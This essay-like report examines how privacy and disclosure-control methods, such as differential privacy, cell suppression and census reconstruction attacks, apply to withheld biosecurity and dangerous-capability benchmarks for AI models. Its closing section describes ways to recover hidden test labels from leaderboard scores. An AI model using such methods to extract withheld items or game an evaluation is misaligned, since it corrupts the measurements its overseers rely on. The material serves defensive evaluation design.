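Differential privacy hides what any one item adds to a release, which is the right kind of protection if a hazardous fact appears in only one item. If forty items depend on the fact, removing one of them changes almost nothing. A procedure that preserves group patterns will preserve this one too, so a release can satisfy the definition of differential privacy while making the fact obvious. Kifer and colleagues described the same problem for genomes and shared links.

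It also matters which numbers the developer protects. A model's score is calculated from its grades, not from the wording of the questions, so adding noise to the score makes it harder to tell whether the model got a particular item right. That information is seldom dangerous. The labels and examples published alongside the score are more likely to reveal something dangerous.

#### The harm from a single item

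Agencies accept some risk. Garfinkel and colleagues write that a risk assessment is meant to find risks that an agency can reduce and to decide whether the remaining risk is justified. They suggest remedies in case something goes wrong, such as monitoring services or new identification numbers for the victims. These remedies would be of little use if a method for causing mass harm leaked, because the potential victims are not in the data set and the method, unlike an identification number, cannot be replaced.

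The number or share of test items exposed is also a poor measure of how much damage a leak does. The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues recommended calculating disclosure measures over all records, not over a subset chosen for its vulnerability. This makes sense for comparing releases of data about people. But if a release exposes one of a test's 300 hazardous items, the exposure rate is only 0.3%, even if that item is the most dangerous one. Other items may be harmless even when fully exposed, because their answers are in ordinary textbooks.

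#### What the reader already knows

Many older methods of disclosure control require an agency to guess what outsiders know. Garfinkel and colleagues advise agencies to assume that people around the world may keep trying to identify those in a public data set, and note that friends and relatives may have useful private knowledge. The differential privacy limit is attractive partly because it holds regardless of what the reader knows.

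That advantage is smaller for hazardous items, because it covers only what one item adds. A beginner may learn nothing from a vague topic label, but the same label may be enough of a hint for a specialist who lacks only the last step of a method. Dwork and Naor's proof was about people, but the difficulty is similar, since how much a release gives away depends on knowledge the publisher can't see. Public information may need protection too. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that gathering and distributing public facts can create new privacy risks, which parallels the attention hazard.

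#### A few hundred items and a nation

Census tables usually cover large populations, but people still stand out in small groups. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* reports that 44% of the US population are the only person of their sex and age in their census block, and that the figure is over 95% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Dangerous capability evaluations often have far fewer questions than a census has people. OpenAI's Gryphon set has 60 questions, so an equal split among ten topics would put six in each.

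Noise also reduces accuracy more when a test is small. Suppose two versions of a 60-item test differ in 12 items, and a model's true score is 40% on one and 60% on the other. With an ε of 0.1, the group limit for 12 items is e^1.2, so no published result can be more than about 3.3 times as likely with one version as with the other. No procedure can therefore publish a figure within ten points of the true score more than about 77% of the time for both versions. In a town of a million people, the same 20-point difference would involve 200,000 records, and the limit would be far too loose to affect accuracy.

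A ten-point error could change how people interpret a real result. GPT-6 Astra's raw score on the Gryphon set was ten questions, or about 17 points, below the expert threshold. A developer could add less noise by choosing a larger ε, but that would weaken the protection, particularly for items that share a secret.

The argument for borrowing the agencies' methods is therefore only partly right. The methods can limit what a release reveals about one item, though with a considerable loss of accuracy when the test is small. They do not protect a fact shared by many items, and no statistical definition can establish whether a fact is dangerous. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) raises a related concern about people, arguing that sensitive aggregate information should be protected because someone can manipulate a community without identifying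 any of its members. The experts surveyed by Pilgram and colleagues took a narrower view, agreeing that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people in the data and that penalizing accurate predictions about anyone else requires "a broader ethical framework".

### Three hard cases

*A topic label that points to a method.* Suppose one label in a developer's published list of topics would lead a knowledgeable reader to a dangerous method that few people had considered. If the label applies to a single item, publishing it is an attribute disclosure, and a differentially private procedure would have to make that item's presence hard to detect. If the label applies to forty items, the same procedure could publish it almost every time, since no single item makes much difference. The reader learns the same thing in both cases. The forty-item case is closer to group attribute disclosure, for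 which Hundepool and colleagues recommend adding ambiguity so that a group's members do not all fall into one or a few categories. A developer could similarly merge the topic into a broader one, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the items are relevant to the stated threat.

A score showing that safeguards fail on a topic reveals nothing about the content of any item. If the failure is consistent across many items, the score is a general finding, like the link between smoking and cancer, and would not count as a breach under the statistical definitions. Someone with bad intentions could still use it to learn which model to use and what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's advice against naming such a model deals with this case better than the statistical definitions. Whether the score is a leak depends on whether the developer meant to hide the weakness.

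Suppose 30 of the 60 items in a test can be answered only by someone who knows the same hazardous fact. Withholding or disguising one of them does little to protect that fact, because the other 29 still depend on it. If each item has an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for the group of 30 has an ε of 3, which placed no limit on the snooper in the earlier example.

The developer could instead treat the 30 items as one record with an ε of 0.1. Kifer and colleagues describe a similar choice for social media data in their 2020 guidelines, where an organization can protect each action separately or everything a user has done. They consider protecting the whole user much more desirable, but it usually makes the published data less accurate. In the 60-item test, changing the model's grades on all 30 items could move its true score by 50 points, yet the published results would have to look almost the same.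 By the same reasoning as before, no procedure could publish a score within 25 points of the true one much more than half the time for both sets of grades. Even that much noise would protect only the grades. To protect the fact, the developer would have to keep it out of every label, description and example, and only someone who understands the subject can check for that.

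## Metadata about hidden items

Three biosecurity benchmarks from July 2026 withhold most of their items but describe them in detail. Although they test whether a model will answer a dangerous request rather than how capable it is, outsiders face the same problem in checking them as in checking a withheld capability test.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three sets by risk. It recommends that models refuse the most dangerous set for almost everyone, answer the second only for verified scientists, and answer the third, on ordinary biology, for anyone. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives AI agents Routine tasks drawn from published research and Red-Team tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) presents each of 24 misuse scenarios in 20 ways and grades the answers on a four-level scale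 from a refusal to a complete procedure.

| | *BioTIER* | *BioSecBench-Refusal* | *BioDisclose* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 542 prompts | 107 tasks | 480 prompts |
| Split | 249 highest-risk, 149 dual-use, 144 that models should answer | 61 Routine, 46 Red-Team | 80 in each of six domains |
| Writers | 15 experts with PhDs | 14 subject-matter experts | "Expert-authored" |
| Review | Three rounds, with consensus required | Internal peer review | A second reviewer, then adjudication |
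| Main labels | Risk set, theme, type of biological agent, whether the agent is regulated, presumed skill of the user | Threat category, agent class, biosafety level, research topic, organism, type of data | Domain, scenario, framing, wording |
| Public examples | Nine prompts | Two tasks | Sanitized descriptions |

### What outsiders can check

Counts are the easiest metadata to check because they have to agree with one another. BioTIER's three sets add up to its stated total of 542. *BioSecBench-Refusal* reports 5,136 runs, which matches 16 combinations of model and agent software run three times on each of 107 tasks. Only 4,627 runs produced a verdict, because the others yielded no usable output. The paper counts such runs as not blocked, so a reader can tell without seeing any of the tasks that its refusal rates may be slightly too low.

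Counts also show which results rest on too few items to be reliable. BioTIER has six prompts for each of the 24 themes that models should answer questions about, so a model that wrongly refuses one prompt loses 17 percentage points on that theme. *BioSecBench-Refusal* tags its tasks by biosafety level, a four-step scale of laboratory containment. Nearly all the agents refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, and the gap grew from level 1 to level 3. *BioSecBench-Refusal* draws no conclusion about level 4 because it has few tasks at that level.

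A large number of items can be misleading if many of them are alike. BioDisclose has 480 prompts but only 24 scenarios, and a model that reveals details in one version of a scenario may well do so in the others. Each prompt therefore has an identifier that records its domain, scenario, framing and wording. Zhu and colleagues use the identifiers to calculate margins of error. They draw 24 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, keep all 20 prompts from each, and calculate the share of answers with detailed technical content. They do this 10,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of results. Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed answers to 9.2% of the prompts, with a range of 3.1% to 16.7%. Treating the 480 prompts as unrelated would have given a range of about 6.6% to 11.7%, which is far too narrow.

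Anyone who has the identifiers and the grades can repeat this calculation without reading a prompt. Zhu and colleagues designed their release policy with this in mind, so it allows them to publish labels and outcomes separately from the text and to treat answers according to how much they reveal. They can usually share refusals and general discussion after routine screening. Detailed answers may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of the public release.

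The records also show whether the provider blocked a request before the model could answer, so readers can test how the paper's treatment of blocked requests affects its results. GPT-5.6-Sol gave detailed answers to 103 of the 480 prompts, or 21.5%. The provider blocked 93 prompts, which Zhu and colleagues count as refusals because the user received nothing. Without them, the rate is 103 out of 387, or 26.6%. The first figure is more relevant for assessing the product as sold, and the second for assessing how the model responds to requests that pass the filter.

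A model's score can also change with the date of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the prompts in BioTIER's two riskier sets in its first run and 73.5% on July 2, 2026, though the prompts and grading were the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats such changes as evidence that developers modify their safeguards over time. SecureBio, which built the benchmark, now publicly tracks the scores.

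### Authors and coverage

Information about who wrote a test helps an outsider judge whether the writers were qualified, but it is hard to confirm. Marshall and colleagues say that their 15 experts have PhDs and know virology, microbiology, biosecurity or related fields. They thank an anonymous group of experts for helping write the prompts, so readers can't look up everyone's credentials. The anonymity may be justified, since a list of people who know how to write such prompts could itself be sensitive. They also disclose that several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, and say that funders had no role in the prompts, methods or analysis. Zhu and colleagues reveal less about their writers, describing the person who drafted each scenario only as "domain-informed".

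A benchmark can support a claim of broad coverage only if it lists what it was meant to cover. Marshall and colleagues divided each risk set into themes and each theme into narrower categories, looked for gaps, and had experts write more prompts to fill them. They also had two Gemini models rate every prompt on five-level scales for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. The models rated each prompt three times, and the team averaged the ratings.

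The ratings showed that the prompts models should answer are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the ones they should refuse. Marshall and colleagues explain that this is mainly because they deliberately included basic questions about risky subjects. It is still a weakness in the design, because a model could score fairly well by reacting to a prompt's style instead of its danger. The ratings also helped to show that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do.

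Topic labels can also help a reader decide whether a result is relevant to a particular threat. BioDisclose covers six domains, including animal research and the misuse of human tissue samples, and some of its scenarios are about consent and research ethics more than mass harm. None of Claude Sonnet 5's 44 detailed answers was in pathogen biology. For someone worried about biological weapons, that result is more informative than the overall rate of 9.2%, although it is based on only four scenarios.

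Labels are weaker evidence that individual items are relevant. *BioSecBench-Refusal* adapts its threat categories from the Fink Report, a US National Research Council study of biological research that could be misused. An outsider can therefore see that the benchmark follows an established list of concerns, but can't tell whether each task covers an important part of its category.

### Labels that readers have to trust

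In a refusal test, the answer key is the set of labels for whether a model should refuse. BioTIER's review process is good evidence that its experts chose these labels carefully, but it does not show that other experts would agree with them. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that classifying risk involves subjective judgment and that some borderline cases may remain.

The labels in *BioSecBench-Refusal* are harder to judge from outside. Refusal rates on the Red-Team tasks ranged from 1% to 62%. The paper concludes that models failed to recognize many threats, which is plausible, but the rates would also be low if some hazards were too obscure for a competent biologist to find in the attached files, and the tags cannot rule this out. The paper accepts that developers may reasonably set different thresholds for refusing the Routine tasks, so these tasks have no single correct answer. However,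 each Routine task cites a published study in which the work would have been relevant, so an auditor with access to the full set could check where the task came from.

LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, later ran it on Grok 4.6 and reported the best result of any model it had tested. The company ranked the models by a weighted sum of hazards refused and routine work completed. The ranking depends on both the weights and the labels, and an outsider who has seen only two of the 107 tasks can do little to check the labels.

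BioDisclose gives more evidence about its grades than about its scenarios. Two people independently graded 250 answers without seeing the software's grades. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.932, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The software matched the final human grade 91.2% of the time, but of the answers in this sample that it classed as detailed or worse, about 15% received a milder grade from the human graders. These figures support the claim that people can apply the scale consistently, but they do not establish that the scale measures danger. Zhu and colleagues say that it does not test whether an answer is correct or would work in practice.

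Some metadata are too sensitive to publish in full. For each BioDisclose scenario, the record defines five critical details that would make an answer more useful to someone attempting the misuse. An auditor would want these definitions to check the grades, but publishing them could be as hazardous as publishing the prompts. The release policy keeps such details under controlled access.

### How agencies hide a number

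Statistical agencies often leave the riskiest figures out of the tables they publish, a method called cell suppression. According to *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer on US federal practice, some agencies hide any count of fewer than three respondents, and others hide any count of fewer than five.

A minimum of three prevents a simple subtraction. If a table gives the combined sales of two mining companies, each can subtract its own sales to learn the other's. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, shows that a total can be unsafe even with more companies in it. Suppose that total sales are 100,000 and that the two largest companies sold 50,000 and 49,000. The second company can work out that the first sold at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high. The chapter therefore recommends hiding a total X whenever

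X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions and p is a percentage that the agency chooses.

Hiding the risky numbers in a table is not enough if the table also gives totals. The primer illustrates this with an invented table that counts delinquent children by county and by the education of the head of the household. Asterisks mark the six counts below five.

| Education | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta | Total |
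|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 20 | 3* | 12 | 50 |
| Medium | 1* | 10 | 10 | 14 | 35 |
| High | 3* | 10 | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Very high | 1* | 15 | 2* | 2* | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 135 |

If the agency hid only those six counts, readers could recover all of them. Gamma's would be the only gap in the first row, so 50 − 15 − 20 − 12 gives 3. Delta's column would also have one gap, and 35 − 12 − 14 − 7 gives 2. Similar subtractions fill in the rest. The agency therefore has to hide some harmless counts as well, which statisticians call complementary suppression. Here is one attempt:

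| Education | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 20 | hidden | hidden | 50 |
| Medium | hidden | hidden | 10 | 14 | 35 |
| High | hidden | hidden | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Very high | hidden | 15 | hidden | hidden | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 135 |

Every row and column with a hidden count now has at least two, so no hidden count can be found with a single subtraction. But the totals for Alpha and Beta add up to 75, and the published counts in those columns add up to 50, so the five hidden counts there must add up to 25. By the same method, the four hidden counts in the Medium and High rows must add up to 24. Those four are all among the five in the Alpha and Beta columns, so the fifth, Alpha's count in the Very high row, must be 1.

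The primer's safe version also hides nine of the table's 16 inner counts to protect six. It publishes Beta's counts of 10 and instead hides Gamma's Medium count and Delta's High count, so readers can deduce only that Alpha's last count is between 0 and 5.

Choosing the extra cells by hand is risky. The State of Oregon tells its staff to check whether readers could calculate a hidden value and, if so, generally to hide the next smallest value too. That works for a single row, but the example above shows how easily someone could miss a combination of rows and columns. Cox (2009) warned in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* that many organizations still chose cells by hand or with software that imitated the same reasoning. Cox recommended mathematical optimization instead.

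Cox also found that agencies can weaken their protection by describing it in too much detail. In one of his examples, readers can work out from the totals that a hidden figure lies between 2 and 15 (it is 10). A reader who also knows that the figure belongs to a single company and that the agency set p at 20 can use Cox's formula to narrow the range to 2.5–12.5. He therefore advised agencies not to publish p.

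### A theme without a name

Marshall and colleagues found that one theme in their highest-risk set accounted for a large share of the dangerous prompts that the four best models answered. Most of the 52 models failed to refuse it. They report the theme as "CA-1, anonymized for safety".

Here the results are public but the topic names are withheld, because the danger comes from knowing which topic the safeguards miss. A statistical agency that suppresses a cell in a table does the opposite, publishing the row's name and withholding the number. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance would instead withhold the name of a model with a serious weakness, which also keeps readers from connecting the weakness to a particular model. Marshall and colleagues name the models, which lets readers compare them and puts pressure on developers to improve.

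Marshall and colleagues also use something like complementary suppression. In a chart of how results on the dangerous themes changed between the two runs, they give every theme an anonymous label. If they had named all but one, readers could have found the missing name by elimination.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Agencies hide small counts because they describe few people, but a theme can be equally dangerous to name whether it has five prompts or fifty. An agency can also calculate how closely readers could estimate a hidden count, which doesn't work for a hidden name because it has no numerical range.

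The missing name makes the finding hard for an auditor to interpret. Developers may have overlooked a serious danger, or the benchmark's experts may have included prompts in the highest-risk set that many developers consider acceptable to answer. Someone would have to read the prompts to tell which. Marshall and colleagues accept requests to use BioTIER for legitimate model evaluation, so a developer that wants to close the gap can ask for access.

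## Summary statistics

Developers publish scores more readily than anything else about a withheld test, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly a score can support a conclusion. A score might also reveal something about a single test item, even though it is computed over many. Statistical agencies long assumed that tables of counts were unlikely to reveal anything about individuals, until researchers at the US Census Bureau rebuilt millions of individual records from the Bureau's own tables.

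### What a score tells an auditor

Suppose that a model gets half the items in a test right. The result is an estimate of how it would do on the much larger set of similar items that the test's authors could have written. If the items are independent, so that luck on one has nothing to do with luck on another, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. For a score of 50% on 46 items, the size of the Red-Team set in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the margin is about 14 points either way. The model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. For 249 items, the size of BioTIER's highest-risk set, the margin is about 6 points. An organization has to write four times as many items to halve the margin.

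Test items are often not independent. BioDisclose reuses its scenarios, so its 480 prompts were only about as informative as 70 unrelated ones, judging by the range that Zhu and colleagues calculated for Claude Sonnet 5. An auditor who knows only the average score and the number of prompts can't correct for this.

The formula also accounts only for chance in the choice of items. GPT-6 Astra's raw score on the Gryphon questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the score fell about 17 points short of the expert baseline. But OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raised the score by almost 27 points, which shows that how a developer treats refusals can matter more than the size of the test.

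The spread of scores across repeated runs helps an auditor tell whether a model gets the same items right each time. A model that averages 50% on 46 items may always get the same 23 right, so that its score never changes, or it may have an even chance on each item, so that its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The second kind of model may be more dangerous, because a user can ask again. Over three attempts it would answer almost 88% of the items correctly at least once, although the user might not know which answer was correct. A margin of error based only on repeated runs would be zero for the first kind, which is misleading because 46 items are still a small sample.

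Human baselines are estimates too. If 12 experts take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a margin of error of about 10 points. A model that beats this average may still be well below the best of the 12, so an auditor would want the individual scores.

Breaking scores down by topic can show where a model is strong, but each topic's score is based on fewer items. For one of BioTIER's six-prompt themes, the formula gives a margin of plus or minus 40 points at a score of 50%, and it is crude for so few prompts. With 24 themes, about one would fall outside its 95% range by luck even if the model's true score were the same on all of them. The gap in BioTIER's unnamed theme is more convincing because it appeared in most of the models tested, although they were all given the same prompts.

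### How totals reveal single records

Each extra breakdown of the scores helps an auditor but also reveals more about the results on individual items. If a model gets six out of six on a topic, a reader knows its result on every item in that topic. A score of three out of six leaves 20 possible combinations of right and wrong answers, but further scores that group the same items by difficulty or format may rule most of them out.

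In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how far this can go. They imagined a secret list of n records, d₁ to dₙ, each either 0 or 1. A reader may name any set of records, q, and ask how many of them are 1. The publisher protects the records by giving an answer, a(q), that can be wrong by up to E:

|a(q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum covers the records in q

If the publisher answers for every possible set, a reader can recover all but at most 4E of the records. The reader looks for any list that fits all the answers to within E. The true list also fits them to within E, so the two lists' totals for any set differ by at most 2E. For the set of records that are 1 in the true list and 0 in the reader's, the totals differ by the size of the set, so it has at most 2E members. The same is true of the records that are 0 in the true list and 1 in the reader's, so the reader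 gets at most 4E records wrong.

Checking every set is impractical for a long list, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that if E grows more slowly than √n, a reader with ordinary computing power can recover nearly all the records from about n(log n)² randomly chosen sets. A publisher therefore has to add errors of at least the order of √n to be safe against a reader who asks about that many sets. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) calls this the database reconstruction theorem and argues that it "sounded the death knell" for the methods agencies typically used.

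For a 60-item test, √n is nearly 8 items, or 13 percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how errors must grow as lists get longer and assumes far more answers than a model report contains. A total and ten topic scores usually can't determine 60 separate results, since many patterns of right and wrong answers would produce the same numbers.

Reconstruction can need surprisingly few numbers when the statistics are detailed, however. A teaching example from 2019 invents a census block with seven residents, about whom the agency publishes these figures:

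| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The agency hides seven other rows, including single adults and white men, because each covers fewer than three people. A patient reader can still work out every resident's record by hand.

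The ages of the four Black residents add up to 194, and those of the three Black females to 110. The only Black male is therefore 84. The three males' ages add up to 132 and the middle one is 30, so the third male is 18. He and the 30-year-old must be white. The white residents' ages add up to 72, which makes the white female 24.

The median age of the three Black females is 36, so one of them is 36, and the other two ages add up to 74. The median age of all four Black residents is 51, so the middle two ages add up to 102. One of these is 36, so the other is 66, and the youngest Black female is 8. All seven residents' ages add up to 266 and the married adults' ages to 216, so the ages of the three unmarried people add up to 50 and must be 8, 18 and 24.

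The agency could protect this block by also hiding the row for Black females, because two different sets of records would then fit the remaining figures, and no complete record would appear in both. But a national census has millions of blocks and publishes far more about each.

### The 2010 census study

*Anonymization*, a review of privacy research, identifies only one documented case in which this kind of reconstruction succeeded on real statistics that were already published. In that case, the Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 census, as Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

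The Bureau had protected the 2010 data mainly by swapping the locations of some households before making the tables. It treated the swapped file of 308,745,538 people as confidential. It released individual records for only a 10% sample of this file and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet it published exact tables from the same file for single census blocks, some of which had one resident. Treating records and tables so differently made sense only if tables reveal less than the records behind them.

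Abowd and colleagues tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. In a one-person block in Yankton, South Dakota, three tables are enough to show that the resident was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team turned every published count into an equation and used optimization software to find a list of residents that satisfied all the equations. Each reconstructed record gives a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

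A list that fits the tables may not be the true one, so the team calculated, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two lists that fit. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, that share was zero, so only one list was possible and it had to match the swapped file exactly. An outsider could establish this from the published tables alone. These blocks tend to be small, which is why they hold less than a third of the population. Across the whole country, at most about 20% of the records could differ between two lists that fit.

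This result sorts ages into 38 groups, with single years up to 21 and wider bands after that. When the team left out two of the 34 tables, the number of people in exactly reconstructed blocks fell from 97 million to 83 million. So each extra table can expose people whom the others did not.

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* defines reconstruction as building a record-by-record copy of a confidential database from its published statistics. The reconstructed records have no names, and reidentification is the further step of linking them to people. Abowd and colleagues matched the reconstructed records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Where the block, sex and age matched, they attached the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the name. They then checked the results against the original census responses, which an outsider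 could not do.

The attack's success depended heavily on the list of names it used. Using commercial data from around 2010, it linked 166 million people to a reconstructed record and got the race and ethnicity of 68 million right. Using names and personal details from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with nearly perfect data, it got 208 million of 268 million right.

The study's most important result is about a much smaller group, the 3.4 million people in the exactly reconstructed blocks who were each the only person of their sex and age group in their block and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. With the best list of names, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a record and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million. With commercial data, it got 560,000 of 587,000 right. The published summary says that an attacker can correctly infer the race and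 ethnicity of the 3.4 million with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from the 2.4 million who were linked.

### The dispute over the study

The Bureau released earlier versions of these results from 2019 onward, and several researchers argued that the attack was no better than guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had never compared the attack with chance. The Bureau had by then reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a randomly drawn combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. When they also assumed that everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity, they estimated a match rate of 40.9%,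 not far below the Bureau's. They noted that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, although reconstruction should work best in small ones.

*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) replied that the simulation counted matches wrongly. The Bureau matched each real person to at most one record, but the simulation let many guesses match the same person. Someone who guessed "50-year-old woman" every time would score about 57% by the simulation's method, even though such women were less than 1% of the population.

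The reply is right about the simulation, but the critics were also right that the attack needed a comparison with guessing. The comparison in the 2025 study partly supports them. With the commercial list, always guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was correct for 76 million people, compared with 68 million for the reconstruction. With the best list, the two were almost equal. The national totals are therefore weak evidence of harm. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) objects to them for a related reason, arguing that a change in procedure raised the Bureau's reported risk from very small to as much as 78% by counting random matches as confirmed ones.

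In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) used real data to guess people's race and ethnicity from their address alone, assuming that they matched the majority of their block. He was right 75% of the time for 98% of respondents, which was as precise as the Bureau's attack and covered more people. For 11% of respondents the guess was virtually certain, because everyone in the block had the same race and ethnicity. The method worked about as well on a version of the 2010 data to which the Bureau had applied its new privacy protections for 2020. Francis did not consider this a breach, since the Bureau publishes block data partly to permit such inferences. He concluded that the Bureau had measured privacy badly and had no compelling evidence that it needed the new protections.

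Jarmin and colleagues agree that a guess based on the neighbors is not a breach. But they reply that the guess is always wrong for anyone who differs from the majority, and that these people are most at risk. They add that swapping and nearly 6 million imputed records, in which the Bureau filled in a missing person's details, made the blocks look more uniform than they were.

The 2025 results support this reply. In the group of 3.4 million, the reconstruction was right about race and ethnicity 95.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing the most common race and ethnicity and 20.2% for guessing in proportion to the block's population. This difference is hard to explain unless the tables were revealing those people's own answers.

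Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that too many lists fit the tables for any one to be evidence. His example was a tract (a group of blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, with 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29. The tables gave their exact ages for the tract but only the age group for each block, so there were 308,880 ways to assign the ages. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions for all 338 men of that age group in the tract and matched each one to an invented list of identities. No record received the same identity all ten times, and on average two reconstructions agreed for only 16% of the records.

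Jarmin and colleagues replied that he had left out published detail, including most of the 63 race categories, and had illustrated his case with a block of 450 people when the average was 50. More importantly, his uncertainty was about exact age. An attacker who knows that only one man in a block is in his late twenties does not need to know whether the census recorded him as 26 or 27. Both sides' calculations can therefore be correct, since the tables often fit many lists by exact age but only one by age group. The Bureau's calculation is more relevant to identifying people, because so many people are the only one of their sex and age in their block.

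Critics also doubt that anyone would bother with such an attack. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Ruggles and Van Riper add that race and age are not very sensitive and are often easy to find elsewhere. Jarmin and colleagues answer that the Bureau does not generally confirm suspected breaches, and that an attacker exploiting one has no reason to report it. Abowd and colleagues argue that the same method could expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

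### What the 2020 census did instead

For 2020 the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy, which added random noise to every population count below the state level. Abowd and colleagues applied this system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. They also tried stronger and weaker swapping. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million people most at risk, using the best list of names.

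| Protection | People linked to a record | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct | Accuracy of the published tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as in 2010 | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% | The standard for comparison |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% | Similar to 2010 |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% | Far worse than the 2020 system on most measures |
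| 2020 system | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% | Tuned for uses such as drawing voting districts |

Under the 2020 system, the attack was hardly better than guessing in proportion to the block's population. The share of reconstructed records that matched a real response by age group fell from 91.9% to 36.6%, although Francis had suspected that the attack would work about as well on the new data as on the old.

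The Bureau also considered leaving out risky figures, as it had in 1980. Abowd and colleagues estimate that the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used to draw voting districts, even without complementary suppression.

The noise made the figures for small places less accurate. Francis compared the two versions of the 2010 data and found that the count of a block's main racial or ethnic group usually changed by fewer than ten people. But in blocks with nine residents or fewer, the standard deviation of the change was 2.8 people, which is large relative to the population. Jarmin and colleagues cite a Bureau study that found the data reliable for describing the main racial and ethnic groups in towns of at least 200 to 249 people, and in block groups (clusters of neighboring blocks) of at least 450 to 499. They also argue that, at least for counties, other problems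 cause larger census errors than the noise does. For example, the 2020 census missed an estimated 5% of the Hispanic population. For single blocks, they accept that the noise causes errors about as large as those from other problems.

Researchers still disagree about how different the old method was. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) examines whether the swapping used in 2010 was already differentially private, or very nearly so. If it was, calling a release "differentially private" gives little indication of how well it resists this attack.

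The 2020 approach may not last. The Trump administration has banned the Bureau from using noise to protect people's privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. In *An American privacy emergency*, a statement that other leading researchers also signed, Dwork (2026) argues that the June 4 order confines the Bureau to techniques from the early 1970s. She expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Bureau officials have since conceded that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that figures on race and ethnicity could be among the losses. The reconstruction theorem predicts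 that an agency barred from adding errors must either publish fewer numbers or accept that readers can recover more of the records.

### Hidden labels and leaderboards

Scores on a hidden test can reveal records in a similar way if someone can take the test repeatedly. Organizers of machine learning contests often publish the test inputs, such as medical images, but keep the correct labels secret. Contestants submit their predictions, and a public leaderboard shows each score. If a contestant changes a single answer and the score rises, the new answer is right, so with enough submissions the contestant can learn every label.

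In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a faster way to exploit the scores. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses, discards those that score below half, and answers each item by majority vote among the rest. With 100 yes-or-no items and 100 random submissions, this would get about 71 items right, but the contestant would still do no better than chance on new items. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so most random guesses yield almost no information.

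Some scoring rules reveal much more per submission. Log loss, a common one, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the contestant was. A contestant can choose a different confidence level for each item so that every combination of right and wrong answers gives a different total, then work out from one score which items were right. In 2017 Jacob Whitehill used this method in the first stage of a contest on cervical cancer screening. He achieved a perfect score and placed fourth among 848 contestants without training a model for the task. He advised organizers to base the final ranking on data that the leaderboard had never scored.

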